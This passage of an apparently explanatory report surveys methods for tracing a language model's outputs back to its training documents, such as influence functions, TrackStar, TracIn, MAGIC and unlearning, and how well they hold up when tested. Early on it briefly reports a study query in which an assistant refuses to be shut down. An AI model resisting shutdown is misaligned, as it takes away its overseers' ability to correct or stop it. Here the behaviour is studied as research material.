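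Grosse and colleagues instead used an approximation called EK-FAC, which let them study models with up to 52 billion weights. EK-FAC ignores how weights in different layers interact. Within a layer, each token's part of the gradient is the product of two lists of numbers, the layer's inputs and the gradient at its outputs. EK-FAC records how the inputs vary together in one small table and how the output gradients vary together in another. It uses the two tables to find the main directions in which the loss curves, then measures the curvature along each direction again.

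A layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs has 67 million weights. Its full curvature table would have $4.5\times10^{15}$ entries, while the two small tables together have 285 million.

Grosse and colleagues still had to compute gradients for the training texts, and had enough computing power to do so for only a fraction of them. They used each gradient for dozens of queries. In some searches they also considered only texts that shared distinctive words with the query, which can exclude influential texts. One query was an assistant's refusal to be shut down. In a model with 810 million weights, the most influential texts shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the refusal but had little to do with its meaning. In the 52-billion-weight model, the most influential text was a science-fiction scene in which the computer Hal talks to a crew that is about to leave it behind.

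Grosse and colleagues' scores covered only the weights in the MLP layers, the parts of the model that process each position in the text separately. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) later tested this restriction on a very small model and found that it cut comparison time by about a quarter but reduced accuracy somewhat. The paper also extends the formula to models that developers pre-train and then fine-tune, which Grosse and colleagues had left for later work.

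### Compressing and storing gradients

Each document's gradient contains as many numbers as the model has weights. At 2 bytes per number, the invented case would need

$$4\times10^{8}\times8\times10^{9}\times2\ \text{bytes}=6.4\ \text{exabytes}$$

to store them all. If investigators compressed each gradient to 65,536 numbers, they would need

$$4\times10^{8}\times65{,}536\times2\ \text{bytes}\approx52\ \text{terabytes}$$

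which is a little under five times the space taken by the 100 saved training states.

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) did this for a real 8-billion-parameter model, the same size as the one in the invented case. Its method, TrackStar, covered all 365 million passages in the model's training data, 160 billion tokens in total. The compressed gradients took up 87 TB, which is consistent with storing each number in 4 bytes. At that precision, the invented case would need about 105 TB.

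TrackStar turns each text $z$ into a short list of numbers $G(z)$ and compares it with the list for the query $q$:

$$G(z)=R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{\nabla L(z)}{\sqrt V},\qquad \text{score}(z,q)=\frac{G(z)\cdot G(q)}{|G(z)|\,|G(q)|}$$

$V$ is the optimizer's running average of squared gradients. Dividing by its square root stops a few weights with consistently large gradients from dominating the comparison. Someone with only the released weights would have to estimate $V$ again, which is another reason to keep the optimizer's values. $P$ is a fixed table of random numbers that compresses the result to 65,536 numbers while roughly preserving the dot products between gradients. $R$ is a curvature correction for the compressed numbers. Chang and colleagues compute it partly from the queries to reduce the effect of anything the queries all share, such as a common template.

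Finally, TrackStar divides by the length of each list. Without this step, long irrelevant passages tend to rank high because their gradients are large. But the division also discards the size of the effect, so while TrackStar can rank the 400 million documents, its scores don't predict how much the rate of dangerous answers would fall if the top-ranked documents were missing.

TrackStar shares another weakness with every method that uses only the finished model. When a model has learned a fact thoroughly, its gradient for that fact may be close to zero, so the documents that taught the fact can get low scores. The log-odds measure that Yu and colleagues recommend partly corrects this. They also score each token of a document separately and average only the highest scores. Otherwise, a single sentence of bad safety advice could have little effect on the average for a 1,000-token document.

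### Software for scoring a whole training set

Computing one gradient per document takes about as much arithmetic as training did, or 13,300 GPU-hours in the invented case. This is half the compute of the two retraining runs needed to test a single suspected group, and the gradients can be used to score every document.

*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes a free library that can do this in two ways. It can store the compressed gradients, so that each new question requires only its own gradient and a search through the store. Or it can score the documents as it reads them and keep only the scores, which needs little storage and no compression. With the second method, investigators have to choose their questions beforehand, because any later question requires another pass over the data. The library can also collect gradients during training, which makes it about 17 per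 cent slower.

Another library, *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), saves time by not always writing gradients out in full. Like EK-FAC, it uses the fact that each token's part of a layer's gradient is a product of two lists of numbers. For a document of 1,000 tokens and the layer described above, the lists contain 20 million numbers and the full gradient contains 67 million. The library can compute the dot product of two gradients exactly from the lists, but it has to compare every token of one text with every token of the other, which is slow for long texts. It therefore estimates which method needs less computation for each layer and uses that one. On average it processed 3.2 times as much text per second as the fastest competing library, and it handled models with up to 110 billion parameters on four GPUs.

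All of these methods need a measurement with a gradient. The log-probability of the answer from 3 March has one, but a verdict from a person or program that an answer is dangerous does not. Quirke and colleagues get round this with a technique from reinforcement learning. Suppose the investigators sample 1,000 answers and find 60 dangerous ones. They give each dangerous answer a score $r_i$ of 1 and every other answer a score of 0, and compute

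$$\nabla(\text{rate})\approx\frac{1}{1000}\sum_{i=1}^{1000}(r_i-0.06)\,\nabla\log p(\text{answer}_i)$$

The result is the direction in which moving the weights makes dangerous answers more frequent. Investigators can use it as $\nabla m$ to trace a kind of behaviour instead of one particular wording.

### Following the training path

Influence functions work from the finished model. If the developer saved earlier versions of the model during training, investigators can instead examine how training on each document changed the model at the time.

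One simple method of this kind, TracIn, comes from Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*. It starts from one step of the simplest kind of training, which subtracts the gradient multiplied by the learning rate $\eta$. After a step on example $z$, the loss on a test text $q$ changes by about

$$-\eta\,\nabla L(q)\cdot\nabla L(z)$$

If the model of the four numbers is at $\theta=4$ and the learning rate is 0.1, a step on the number 10 moves $\theta$ to 4.6. The loss on a new number, 8, then falls from 8 to 5.78. This is a drop of 2.22, compared with the 2.4 predicted by the formula.

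TracIn adds up these effects for every time the model trained on $z$. Few developers save the model at every step, so the practical version uses the nearest saved checkpoints. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says this may make it less accurate. In the invented case, the model read each document once, so investigators could compute the gradient for a document it read at step 41,250 using the weights saved at step 41,000.

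What TracIn leaves out is everything that happened afterwards. In the example, suppose training continues on other numbers. Each further step closes a tenth of the gap between the model that saw the 10 and one that didn't. The gap of 0.6 shrinks to 0.21 after ten steps and to 0.003 after fifty. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, set out a formula from 2019 that includes this. If the model read $z$ at step $t$, in a batch of $B$ examples, and training ended at step $T$, leaving $z$ out would change the measurement by about

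$$\frac{\eta_t}{B}\,\nabla m(\theta_T)^{\top}\left[\prod_{s=t+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_sH_s)\right]\nabla L(z,\theta_t)$$

Each factor in the square brackets stands for one later training step, and $I$ is the identity matrix. Later training soon erases a document's effect where the loss curves steeply, but the effect can survive where the loss is nearly flat, even over the 58,750 steps between the bad safety advice and the end of the invented run.

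This formula and the influence function are closely related. Suppose an example came up at every step of a very long run, and the curvature in some direction stayed at $h$. The effects that survive to the end would add up to

$$\eta\left[1+(1-\eta h)+(1-\eta h)^2+\dots\right]=\frac1h$$

which is the inverse curvature of the influence function. The influence function therefore describes a run in which training went on long enough for the order of the data to stop mattering.

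SOURCE, the method of Bae and colleagues, falls between the two. It divides training into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as constant within each, so one short calculation replaces thousands of factors. The segments can be actual stages of training, which lets investigators ask whether a document mattered in pre-training or in fine-tuning. In the experiments by Bae and colleagues, SOURCE needed six checkpoints, so the 100 saved in the invented run would be more than enough.

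Most of these formulas assume the simple training step above, but developers generally use Adam or its variant AdamW. Deng and colleagues found that this mismatch is an important source of error. Their corrected version tracks a document's effect on the optimizer's two running averages as well as on the weights, so it also depends on the optimizer's values. They also found that errors grow with the learning rate and the number of remaining training steps, which is a problem when tracing a document from the middle of a long run.

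### Exact derivatives depend on exact replay

Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, avoids these approximations. It calculates how the final measurement changes with the weight given to each training example, accounting for every step of the actual training run. It uses the REPLAY algorithm from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025).

REPLAY works backwards through training, starting with the gradient of the measurement at the final weights. It loads the state and the batch from the last step and calculates how much each document in that batch affected the measurement through that step. It then calculates how sensitive the measurement is to the state one step earlier, and repeats the process from there until it reaches the first step.

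This requires every state of the run, in reverse order. Storing them all would take about 11,000 TB for the invented run. Engstrom and colleagues avoid storing every state by making training deterministic, so the software can delete a state and recompute it from an earlier one.

The investigators could start with the last stretch, from step 99,000 to step 100,000. They replay it once and keep every 32nd state. Then they replay it again 32 steps at a time, starting from the end, and keep those states only long enough to work back through them. This requires storing about 64 temporary states, or 7 TB, and replaying each stretch twice. They then repeat the procedure for the 99 earlier stretches.

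The most exact attribution method, MAGIC, therefore depends on the replay methods described earlier. It can't be applied to the original run if the developer recorded only the data and the final weights. If the developer also saved the training states but the training software was not deterministic, a replay drifts from the original, and the result describes a slightly different run. The software only needs to be deterministic on the same type of machine.

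Training also has to be smooth, meaning that a slight change in an example's importance changes the result in a steady, predictable way. Engstrom and colleagues found that ordinary training often isn't smooth, and that its derivatives can even be infinite. They fixed this by changing the training procedure, which is impossible for a run that has already finished. Ilyas and Engstrom's simpler remedy is to treat the state after the first few hundred steps as the starting point. The method then can't estimate the influence of documents from those early steps, but that would not matter for documents at step 41,250.

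The derivative is exact, but predicting what happens when a document is missing still means extending a straight line from full importance to none, as in the example where the formula gave −1.5 instead of −2. Ilyas and Engstrom found that the predictions were less accurate when they removed 20 per cent of the data instead of 1 per cent.

For each question, MAGIC takes three to five times as much computing as training, or 40,000 to 66,500 GPU-hours in the invented case. Investigators who already suspect particular documents would do better to repeat the last 59,000 steps without them, which takes 7,850 GPU-hours and doesn't rely on a linear approximation. MAGIC is worth the computing when they have no suspect, because one calculation covers every document and gives a prediction for any group of them. Nobody appears to have used it on a run as long as the invented one. Quirke and colleagues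 applied it to a model with 7 billion parameters, but only to fine-tuning on 130 million tokens.

Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* that a single backward replay can trace any weighted combination of measurements. An inquiry with 50 phrasings of the customer's question could therefore trace their average in one replay. To estimate all 50 separately, Chen and colleagues choose a smaller number of combinations that capture most of what the questions have in common, and reconstruct the individual results from those. Each replay then needs an additional forward calculation.

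### Changing the model and watching the training data

In another group of methods, investigators train the model a little on the answer and see which training documents it then predicts better or worse. This reverses the experiment of testing how a training document affects the answer.

The TracIn formula shows why this can work, since the dot product of two gradients is the same in either order. In the example with the four numbers, a step on 10 lowered the loss on 8 by 2.22, and a step on 8 lowers the loss on 10 by 2.32. The formula predicts 2.4 for both.

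*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer et al., 2026) introduces DABGO, which trains two copies of the model for ten steps each, one to make the answer more likely and the other to make it less likely, while protecting the weights that matter most for the rest of the training data. It then ranks the training texts by the difference between the two copies' losses on each.

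DABGO needs only forward passes over the training data, one for each copy. In the invented case, these would take about 8,900 GPU-hours, less than computing gradients would. But the investigators would have to repeat them for every new answer. The score is also an absolute value, so a text that made the answer more likely can rank beside one that made it less likely. Berdoz and colleagues tested the method on small models trained on at most 230 million tokens.

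The copy that unlearns the answer can easily forget too much. *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew* (Serrà, Goswami and colleagues, 2026) addresses this in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Its method, MUCS, continues ordinary training while the model unlearns one generated image, and stops once the model does about as badly on that image as an untrained one. MUCS then scores each training image by dividing the change in its loss by the sum of its losses before and after unlearning. A rise from 0.1 to 0.2 scores 0.33, while a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 scores 0.09. MUCS also adds the same noise in both measurements, because the loss can vary more with the noise than with the unlearning.

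Serrà and colleagues concede that unlearning an output doesn't establish that a training image caused it. Earlier experiments found only that the two effects correlate. After a model unlearns an answer, a text can become harder to predict because it resembles that answer, even if the model would have given the same answer without training on the text.

If investigators already suspect a group of training examples, they can have the model unlearn the group itself. *GUDA* does this for image generators with whole categories, such as one artistic style, and then measures how much less likely the image in question is under the altered model. This comes closer to answering the counterfactual question, but suppressing what a model has learned may differ from never having taught it.

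Earlier checkpoints offer yet another way to remove a group, called model state arithmetic. In the invented case, the investigators would load the state from step 41,000, train it on the suspected documents alone, and note how the weights change. They would then subtract that change, multiplied by some factor $\alpha$, from the finished model:

$$\theta_{\text{edited}}=\theta_{\text{final}}-\alpha\,(\theta_{\text{41,000 plus documents}}-\theta_{\text{41,000}})$$

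This takes very little computing, but it assumes that later training neither undid the change nor built on it. Investigators also have to choose $\alpha$. As with deletions, they should make the same edit with unrelated documents for comparison.

### Tracing a trait instead of an answer

The documents behind a dangerous instruction may not mention the customer's product at all. They might have made the model more willing to give unsafe advice in general. Kowal and colleagues look for such documents by changing one term in the influence function. They choose a direction $v$ in the activations of one layer that represents a trait, and replace the gradient of the answer with the gradient of the activation along $v$:

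$$\text{score}(z)=\nabla\big(v\cdot a(x)\big)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

Here $a(x)$ is the layer's activations on a test text $x$. One way to find $v$ is to collect activations from texts with and without the trait and find the direction that best separates them. If investigators choose a direction that represents medical vocabulary instead of unsafe advice, the method will find medical documents.

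The full calculation took 1,170 seconds for 1,000 training examples, about the same as an ordinary influence function. At that speed, 400 million documents would take 130,000 hours. This is roughly ten times the estimate from counting arithmetic operations alone, so real searches may take considerably more computing time than estimated here.

Kowal and colleagues also tried a much simpler score, the dot product of $v$ with the activations for each training text. It needs no gradients and took 57 seconds to compute. But the score is high for any text that expresses the trait, including texts the model could already have written and so had little to learn from. A variant corrects for this by subtracting the activations for the model's own response to the same prompt. It took 142 seconds, and it suits fine-tuning data better than ordinary web pages because each fine-tuning example has a prompt.

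### Choosing a method

Quirke and colleagues advise using the method closest to MAGIC that time and computing allow. If a developer released only a model's final weights, investigators cannot trace its pre-training step by step, but they can still trace any fine-tuning they did themselves. The compute figures in the table are for the invented case and include only the arithmetic needed to process the training text.

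| Method | Access needed | Saved states needed | GPU-hours | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function with EK-FAC | Weights, training data | Final | 13,300 for each set of questions | How would the finished model adjust if a document counted slightly less? |
| TrackStar | Weights, training data, ideally the optimizer's averages | Final | 13,300 once, then little per question | Which documents rank highest for this answer? |
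| TracIn | Weights, data order, learning rates | Several | At least 13,300 | Which documents moved the model towards the answer when it read them? |
| SOURCE | As for TracIn | About six | At least 13,300 | Did a document matter, and at which stage of training? |
| MAGIC | Full training states, ordered data, smooth and deterministic training code | Enough to replay every step | 40,000 to 66,500 per question | How would this particular run have turned out without a small group of documents? |
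| DABGO | Weights, training data | Final | 8,900 per answer | Which documents does the model predict differently after training on the answer? |
| Unlearning a group | Weights, the suspected documents | Final | Depends on the group | What does the model do after forgetting these documents? |
| Model state arithmetic | Weights, the suspected documents | Final and one from before the documents | Very few for a small group | What does the model do without the change these documents make to an earlier state? |
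| Concept Influence | Weights, activations, training data | Final | 13,300, or 4,400 for the simplest score | Which documents encourage a general trait? |

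## Testing whether an attribution is right

Each of these methods ranks the 400 million documents, even when the ones at the top had nothing to do with the answer. Nobody knows the true ranking for a real training set, so researchers test the methods in experiments where they can find out part of the truth, usually by retraining models or controlling what goes into the training data.

### The linear datamodeling score

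The standard test checks whether a method's scores predict what happens when models train on only part of the data. Researchers draw random subsets of the training data and train several models on each. For each subset, the prediction is the sum of the scores of its documents, and the result is the average output of the models. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between predictions and results, averaged over many questions. With $M$ subsets and no ties, the correlation for one question is

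$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{M(M^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between subset $i$'s rank by prediction and its rank by result.

Suppose the data in the invented case came from four sources, and a method estimates that forums add 3 percentage points to the rate of dangerous answers, manuals add 2, news adds 1 and computer code subtracts 1. The developer trains models on four subsets of the data.

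| Sources kept | Predicted sum | Rank | Measured rate | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forums and manuals | 5 | 1 | 6% | 1 |
| Forums and news | 4 | 2 | 3% | 3 |
| Manuals and code | 1 | 3 | 4% | 2 |
| News and code | 0 | 4 | 1% | 4 |

The method swapped the middle two, so the squared differences in rank add up to 2 and $\rho=1-12/60=0.8$. Even a random guess would do as well one time in six, because four of the 24 possible orders score 0.8 or more.

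With few subsets, the score also tends to come out too low. Vary and colleagues correct for this using a second measure, $\tau$, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order:

$$\rho_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{(M+1)\,\rho-3\tau}{M-2}$$

In the example, five of the six pairs are in the right order, so $\tau=0.67$ and the corrected score is a perfect 1.0, even though one pair is in the wrong order. The correction is therefore useful only as an average over many questions. On an image classifier, the corrected average from four subsets was typically within about 3 per cent of a reference based on 300. With 32 subsets it was as accurate as the ordinary score with 96. Vary and colleagues also estimate the noise between seeds from two runs per subset, which lets them work out the usual five-seed score with between a half and a fifth of the runs.

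Even with 32 subsets, two seeds and half the data in each run, the invented case would need 64 runs and about 426,000 GPU-hours.

A high score also doesn't guarantee accurate predictions, because ranks ignore the size of an effect. In the earlier example of Shapley values, document groups A and B got 3.5 and 2.5 points. Adding these up puts the four possible selections of groups in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.95. But the sums predict a rate of 3.5 per cent for a model trained on A alone, when the true rate was 1 per cent. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that this measure tests only sums of individual scores, so it can't distinguish between different accounts of how groups work together.

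### Planting documents

Researchers can also add training documents about something that no other training text mentions, then check whether a method finds them. Yu and colleagues did this in a 4-billion-parameter model with their invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value. They asked the model about each fact in a format that no document teaching it had used. For a fact taught by $N$ documents, they counted how many of those documents were among the method's $N$ highest-ranked.

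When only one document taught each fact, TRAK, which compares compressed gradients, found about 90 per cent of those documents. With fifty documents per fact, it found less than 10 per cent, and EK-FAC's share fell from 70 to 45 per cent. Yu and colleagues then added distractors, which copied the question's format but described an irrelevant function, and TRAK found almost none of the right documents. BM25, a standard keyword-search formula, did well throughout because the function names were distinctive.

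The bad safety advice in the invented case could cause both problems, because several dozen documents may repeat it and thousands of harmless ones may discuss the same products. *DataDignity* (2026) builds such problems into its test. It trains models on fabricated encyclopaedia articles and on "anti-documents", and counts it as an error if a method names an anti-document as the source.

Planting a fact in the training data establishes where it came from, but not which copies mattered. If fifty documents teach a fact and the model had learned it after ten, a method that gives the other forty low scores may be right but would still lose marks on the test. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026), which tests attribution on models for tabular data, also warns that a known origin does not prove causation. Proving causation requires training a second model without the documents.

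### Influence functions on pre-training data

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained pairs of GPT-2-type models. For each pair, they picked a grammatical pattern or a set of facts, then trained one model on all the text and the other without the sentences that contained it. They kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong. Then they checked whether three influence methods ranked the removed sentences highest.

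Each test sentence had a nearly identical incorrect partner. The researchers ranked training sentences by how much more each one supported the correct version than the incorrect one. The table shows how many of the top ten contained the pattern or fact being tested, for models trained on about 5 billion tokens.

| What the model had learned | Correct and incorrect versions | Best result in the top ten |
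|---|---|---|
| Which quantifiers follow "there are" | There are few cars / There are all cars | 86% |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | At most 51% |
| Words that need a negative | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | At most 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 30% |
| Facts, general corpus | The right answer / a wrong one | 35% |
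| Facts, Wikipedia | The right answer / a wrong one | 26% |

Many of the high-ranking sentences shared words with the question but did not contain the fact. For the Wikipedia model and one of the methods, 66 per cent of the top ten mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris but not France, and 19 per cent mentioned both. Fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." made up 22 per cent, most of them already counted in those two groups. Sindlinger and colleagues blame the fragments on scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name in a very short text too much weight. TrackStar uses that scaling to stop long passages from ranking too high.

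For reflexives and for words that need a negative, ranking by the correct sentence alone did not work well, and comparing it with the incorrect one was essential. In the invented case, investigators should therefore trace the difference between the dangerous instruction and a safe version that changes as few words as possible.

These results are much worse than the best ones from fine-tuning. Several of Yu and colleagues' methods found nearly all the planted documents about made-up functions when they used log-odds and only the highest-scoring tokens. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Sindlinger and colleagues used the standard formula without those corrections. But pre-training also poses a harder problem. Their Wikipedia model learned about 660 of the 3,221 facts they considered, and the model trained without the relevant sentences lacked only 261 of those, having learned the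 other 400 or so from something else.

An attribution method's success in one setting is weak evidence that it will work in another, even within fine-tuning. *Traceprop* (2026) reports good results on a small model trained from scratch, but almost no signal from any of the methods tested on a pre-trained model fine-tuned for a task it could already partly do.

### Removing documents and training again

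Removing training data and retraining the model measures the data's counterfactual influence directly. Deng and colleagues used this approach to test attribution methods that follow the training path. They left one example out of one training step, completed the rest of the run as before, and compared the change in loss with the predicted change. The table gives the rank correlations for the formula that assumes the simplest optimizer and for their version corrected for AdamW.

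| Model | Learning rate | Simple formula | Corrected for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Small image network | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, further pre-training | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, further pre-training | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion), fine-tuning | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion), fine-tuning | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

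The correction helped every time, but at the higher learning rates even the corrected scores could be nearly useless. On the small image networks, the corrected scores were almost perfect for examples from the last few steps and worse for earlier ones. The documents at step 41,250 were followed by 58,750 steps of training, far more than in any of these tests. Deng and colleagues also derived a way to estimate the error in each example's score without retraining. The estimates had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true errors, again on small image networks, so they might help investigators decide which scores to distrust.

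Luo and colleagues, whose work on unanswerable questions came up earlier, ran the same experiment on safety. They ranked the fine-tuning examples of a 7-billion-parameter model by their influence on refusals, changed some of them and retrained. The table shows scores on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, where a higher score means a safer model. The unaltered model scored 0.841.

| Change | Examples ranked as encouraging refusal | Examples ranked as discouraging refusal | Random examples |
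|---|---|---|---|
| Delete them | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double their weight | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite the responses as refusals | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite the responses to comply | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

If the ranking had been right, deleting the examples ranked as encouraging refusal would have lowered the score, and deleting those ranked as discouraging it would have raised the score. Both deletions lowered the score by the same amount, and deleting random examples lowered it more. Doubling the weights moved the score in the wrong direction both times.

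Rewriting the responses to comply had a large effect, about twice as large for the top-ranked examples as for random ones. On another benchmark the advantage almost disappeared, with scores of 0.334 and 0.346. Investigators usually want to know what effect the original text had, so the deletion results are the relevant ones.

Another test takes less compute than full retraining. Berdoz and colleagues train the finished model a little more on the top-ranked documents and measure how much likelier the answer becomes. They checked this measure against full retraining. The test can expose irrelevant documents, but a document that affects the finished model may have had no lasting effect during the original training.

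### Whether methods agree

It is some reassurance when two methods that work in different ways pick the same documents, but they don't often do so. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven models, each fine-tuned on five tasks. The methods belonged to four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, text similarity judged by a separate model, or shared words. For each combination of model and task, every method scored the same 1,000 documents.

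Rankings from different families of methods had little in common. The researchers also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, and accuracy was consistently above 75 per cent only when both methods came from the same family.

Methods in the same family can disagree too. Correcting gradients for curvature produced rankings almost uncorrelated with those from uncorrected gradients, although the pairwise predictions between them were good. This may be because the pairwise test fits a separate weight for each question, and the weight can be negative. Two methods can therefore pass even if they rank the documents in opposite orders. An inquiry that relied on the wrong method would confuse documents that encouraged the dangerous answer with documents that discouraged it.

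The best way to approximate curvature also depends on the question. Sindlinger and colleagues got the best results on grammar with K-FAC, a simpler relative of EK-FAC, and on facts with TrackStar. Leaving out curvature gave the worst results on both. Each method also has its own settings, and *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) notes that choosing them by retraining takes too much computation to be practical.

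An expert who tries several methods has a fair chance of finding one that supports the client's case, as Schoenegger and Roth warn. Agreement between methods doesn't prove that an attribution is right, since methods from one family may share a bias towards short texts or familiar words.

### Groups of documents

Averaging over many documents removes much of the noise in individual scores. If the errors are independent, the average of 10,000 scores has a hundredth of the noise of a single score.

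Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, studied OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Because they considered single-document scores too noisy to interpret, they sorted web documents by 24 topics and 24 formats, giving 576 bins, and sampled up to 10,000 documents from each. They scored these 5.7 million documents with TrackStar for four benchmarks and averaged the scores within each bin.

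The bins that supported SocialIQA, a test of everyday social reasoning, were very different from those that supported the other three benchmarks, which covered science reasoning, science knowledge and social-science knowledge. Across the 576 bins, SocialIQA's pattern of support correlated at most 0.22 with that of any other benchmark, while the other three correlated with one another at 0.76 to 0.86. The strongest bin for SocialIQA, customer-support text about literature, counted against the other three.

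To test the attributions, the researchers made the model unlearn high-scoring documents from each topic and compared the damage with the damage from unlearning random documents from the same topic. The study's project page, *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (2026), gives the median differences over 24 topics and three seeds.

| Benchmark | Extra accuracy lost, in percentage points | 95% interval |
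|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| Science and technology knowledge | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| Social-science knowledge | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| Science reasoning | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The check clearly succeeded on one of four benchmarks, and for science reasoning the random documents mattered slightly more. Matlin and colleagues call the validation partial. It supports a pattern across groups but doesn't show that any particular document was necessary, and it covers only one model and a small sample of its 1.26 billion distinct documents. They also computed the benchmark side of the scores on the instruction-following version of OLMo 3 but tested unlearning on the base version.

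Averaging doesn't remove a bias that affects every document in a bin, and it can hide the effect of a few documents. If 40 documents in a bin of 10,000 gave bad safety advice, they would have 0.4 per cent of the weight in its average. Investigators could use bins to find out whether customer-support text made the model more willing to give unsafe advice, but probably not to find those 40 documents.

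### What defenders of attribution reply

Texts without the expected property may still have influenced the model. Sindlinger and colleagues found that most such sentences in their grammar tests were relevant in some way. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) tested this by retraining, which took about 5,700 GPU-hours. For 15 grammatical patterns, removing the sentences ranked most influential among those without the pattern lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of random ones. This is good evidence that the rankings contain causal information, though the training sets were small.

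Yu and colleagues argue that the methods fail for fixable reasons. On a separate benchmark of facts, they removed the top-ranked documents, retrained with eight seeds and measured the drop in accuracy. For TRAK, switching to log-odds increased the drop from 8 to 40 per cent. For EK-FAC, using both log-odds and the highest-scoring tokens increased it from 30 to 46 per cent.

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) provides the closest evidence to the invented case, tracing harmful behaviour to fine-tuning examples. Filtering out examples by their attribution scores changed how often an 8-billion-parameter model misbehaved, and scores computed on that same model generally worked best. For pre-training, *STRIDE* (2026) reports scores that predict retraining results for models with up to 1.38 billion parameters, using 256 subsets of the data at each size. Its largest model trained on 18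 billion tokens, less than a twentieth of the number in the invented run.

These results reasonably support using attribution to find candidate documents, but none of them tests whether a method can pick out a few dozen documents from the middle of a long pre-training run.

### Checks before a finding rests on an attribution

Suppose a method ranks 40 documents with bad safety advice among the most influential for the answer of 3 March. The investigators should first confirm that the model trained on them. Ai2, the institute that develops OLMo, makes the same point about tracing in general. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) had to use a public substitute for the models' real training data, and says that its results do not establish that the models trained on the documents or that the documents caused the behaviour. In the invented case, an exact replay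 from step 41,000 to step 42,000 would settle whether the model trained on the 40 documents, and would take 133 GPU-hours.

The investigators should choose the method, its settings and the measurement before they see any ranking, and report every method they try. They should also run a keyword search and score harmless documents about the same products. If the harmless documents rank just as high, the method may only be responding to the subject. Simple comparisons can show that a method adds little. When *Traceprop* tested attribution as a way to find mislabelled examples, one common score gave exactly the same ranking as the size of the gradient, which is much easier to compute.

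Next, they can test the method on this model by adding 40 documents with invented warnings about fictional products at step 41,250, along with 40 look-alikes, and repeating the remaining 58,750 steps of training. The retraining would take about 7,850 GPU-hours, and scoring the planted documents along with a million others would add about 33. If the method can't find the planted warnings after that, they would have little reason to trust its ranking of the real documents.

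The most important check, described earlier, compares a run without the suspected documents with ten runs that each leave out the same number of other documents. Those other documents should match the suspected ones in subject and length. If the suspected documents made no special difference, removing them would still produce the largest fall of the 11 runs one time in 11. Reducing that chance to one in 20 takes 19 comparison runs, or about 157,000 GPU-hours in total. Investigators should record the predicted fall beforehand, because a method can predict the right direction but be far off on the size.

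If the rate of dangerous answers falls from 6 to 1 per cent without the suspected documents but stays between 4 and 7 per cent in all 19 comparison runs, the inquiry can conclude that the documents contributed to this model's behaviour. If the inquiry can't do the runs, it can report that the model was trained on the documents and that a tested method ranked them highly, but it should not say that they caused the answer.

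## When no single source is responsible

The investigators in that example removed all 40 documents at once. If they had removed one at a time, they might have found no effect. Suppose 50 documents in the training data state the same fact, and any ten of them are enough to teach it. The model still learns the fact from the other 49 if the developer removes any one document, but it never learns the fact if the developer removes all 50. Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined when it has more causes than are necessary to produce it.

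Suppose a model gives a certain answer only if its training data includes at least ten of a set of 50 documents. With all 50 included, leave-one-out gives each document an influence of zero, because removing any one leaves 49, although together they account for the whole effect. Shapley values give each document a fiftieth of the effect, because when the documents are added in a random order, only the tenth changes the answer, and each document is equally likely to be the tenth.

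Investigators can't find such groups by trying every combination, because 400 million documents form $8\times10^{16}$ pairs and far more groups of 50. They need a reason to suspect that certain documents belong together, such as a shared claim or a common source. A nearly complete list may also mislead them. If they found and removed 40 of the 50 documents, the model would still learn the fact from the other ten, and the 40 would seem irrelevant.

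### Image generators with removable parts

In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, Dai and Gifford (2026) asked how a generated image would have looked if the generator had never seen a particular unit of training data. A unit could be one image, all the images of one person, or all the works of one artist. Retraining the generator for every unit would have taken too much computing, so they built generators from which they could remove any unit exactly.

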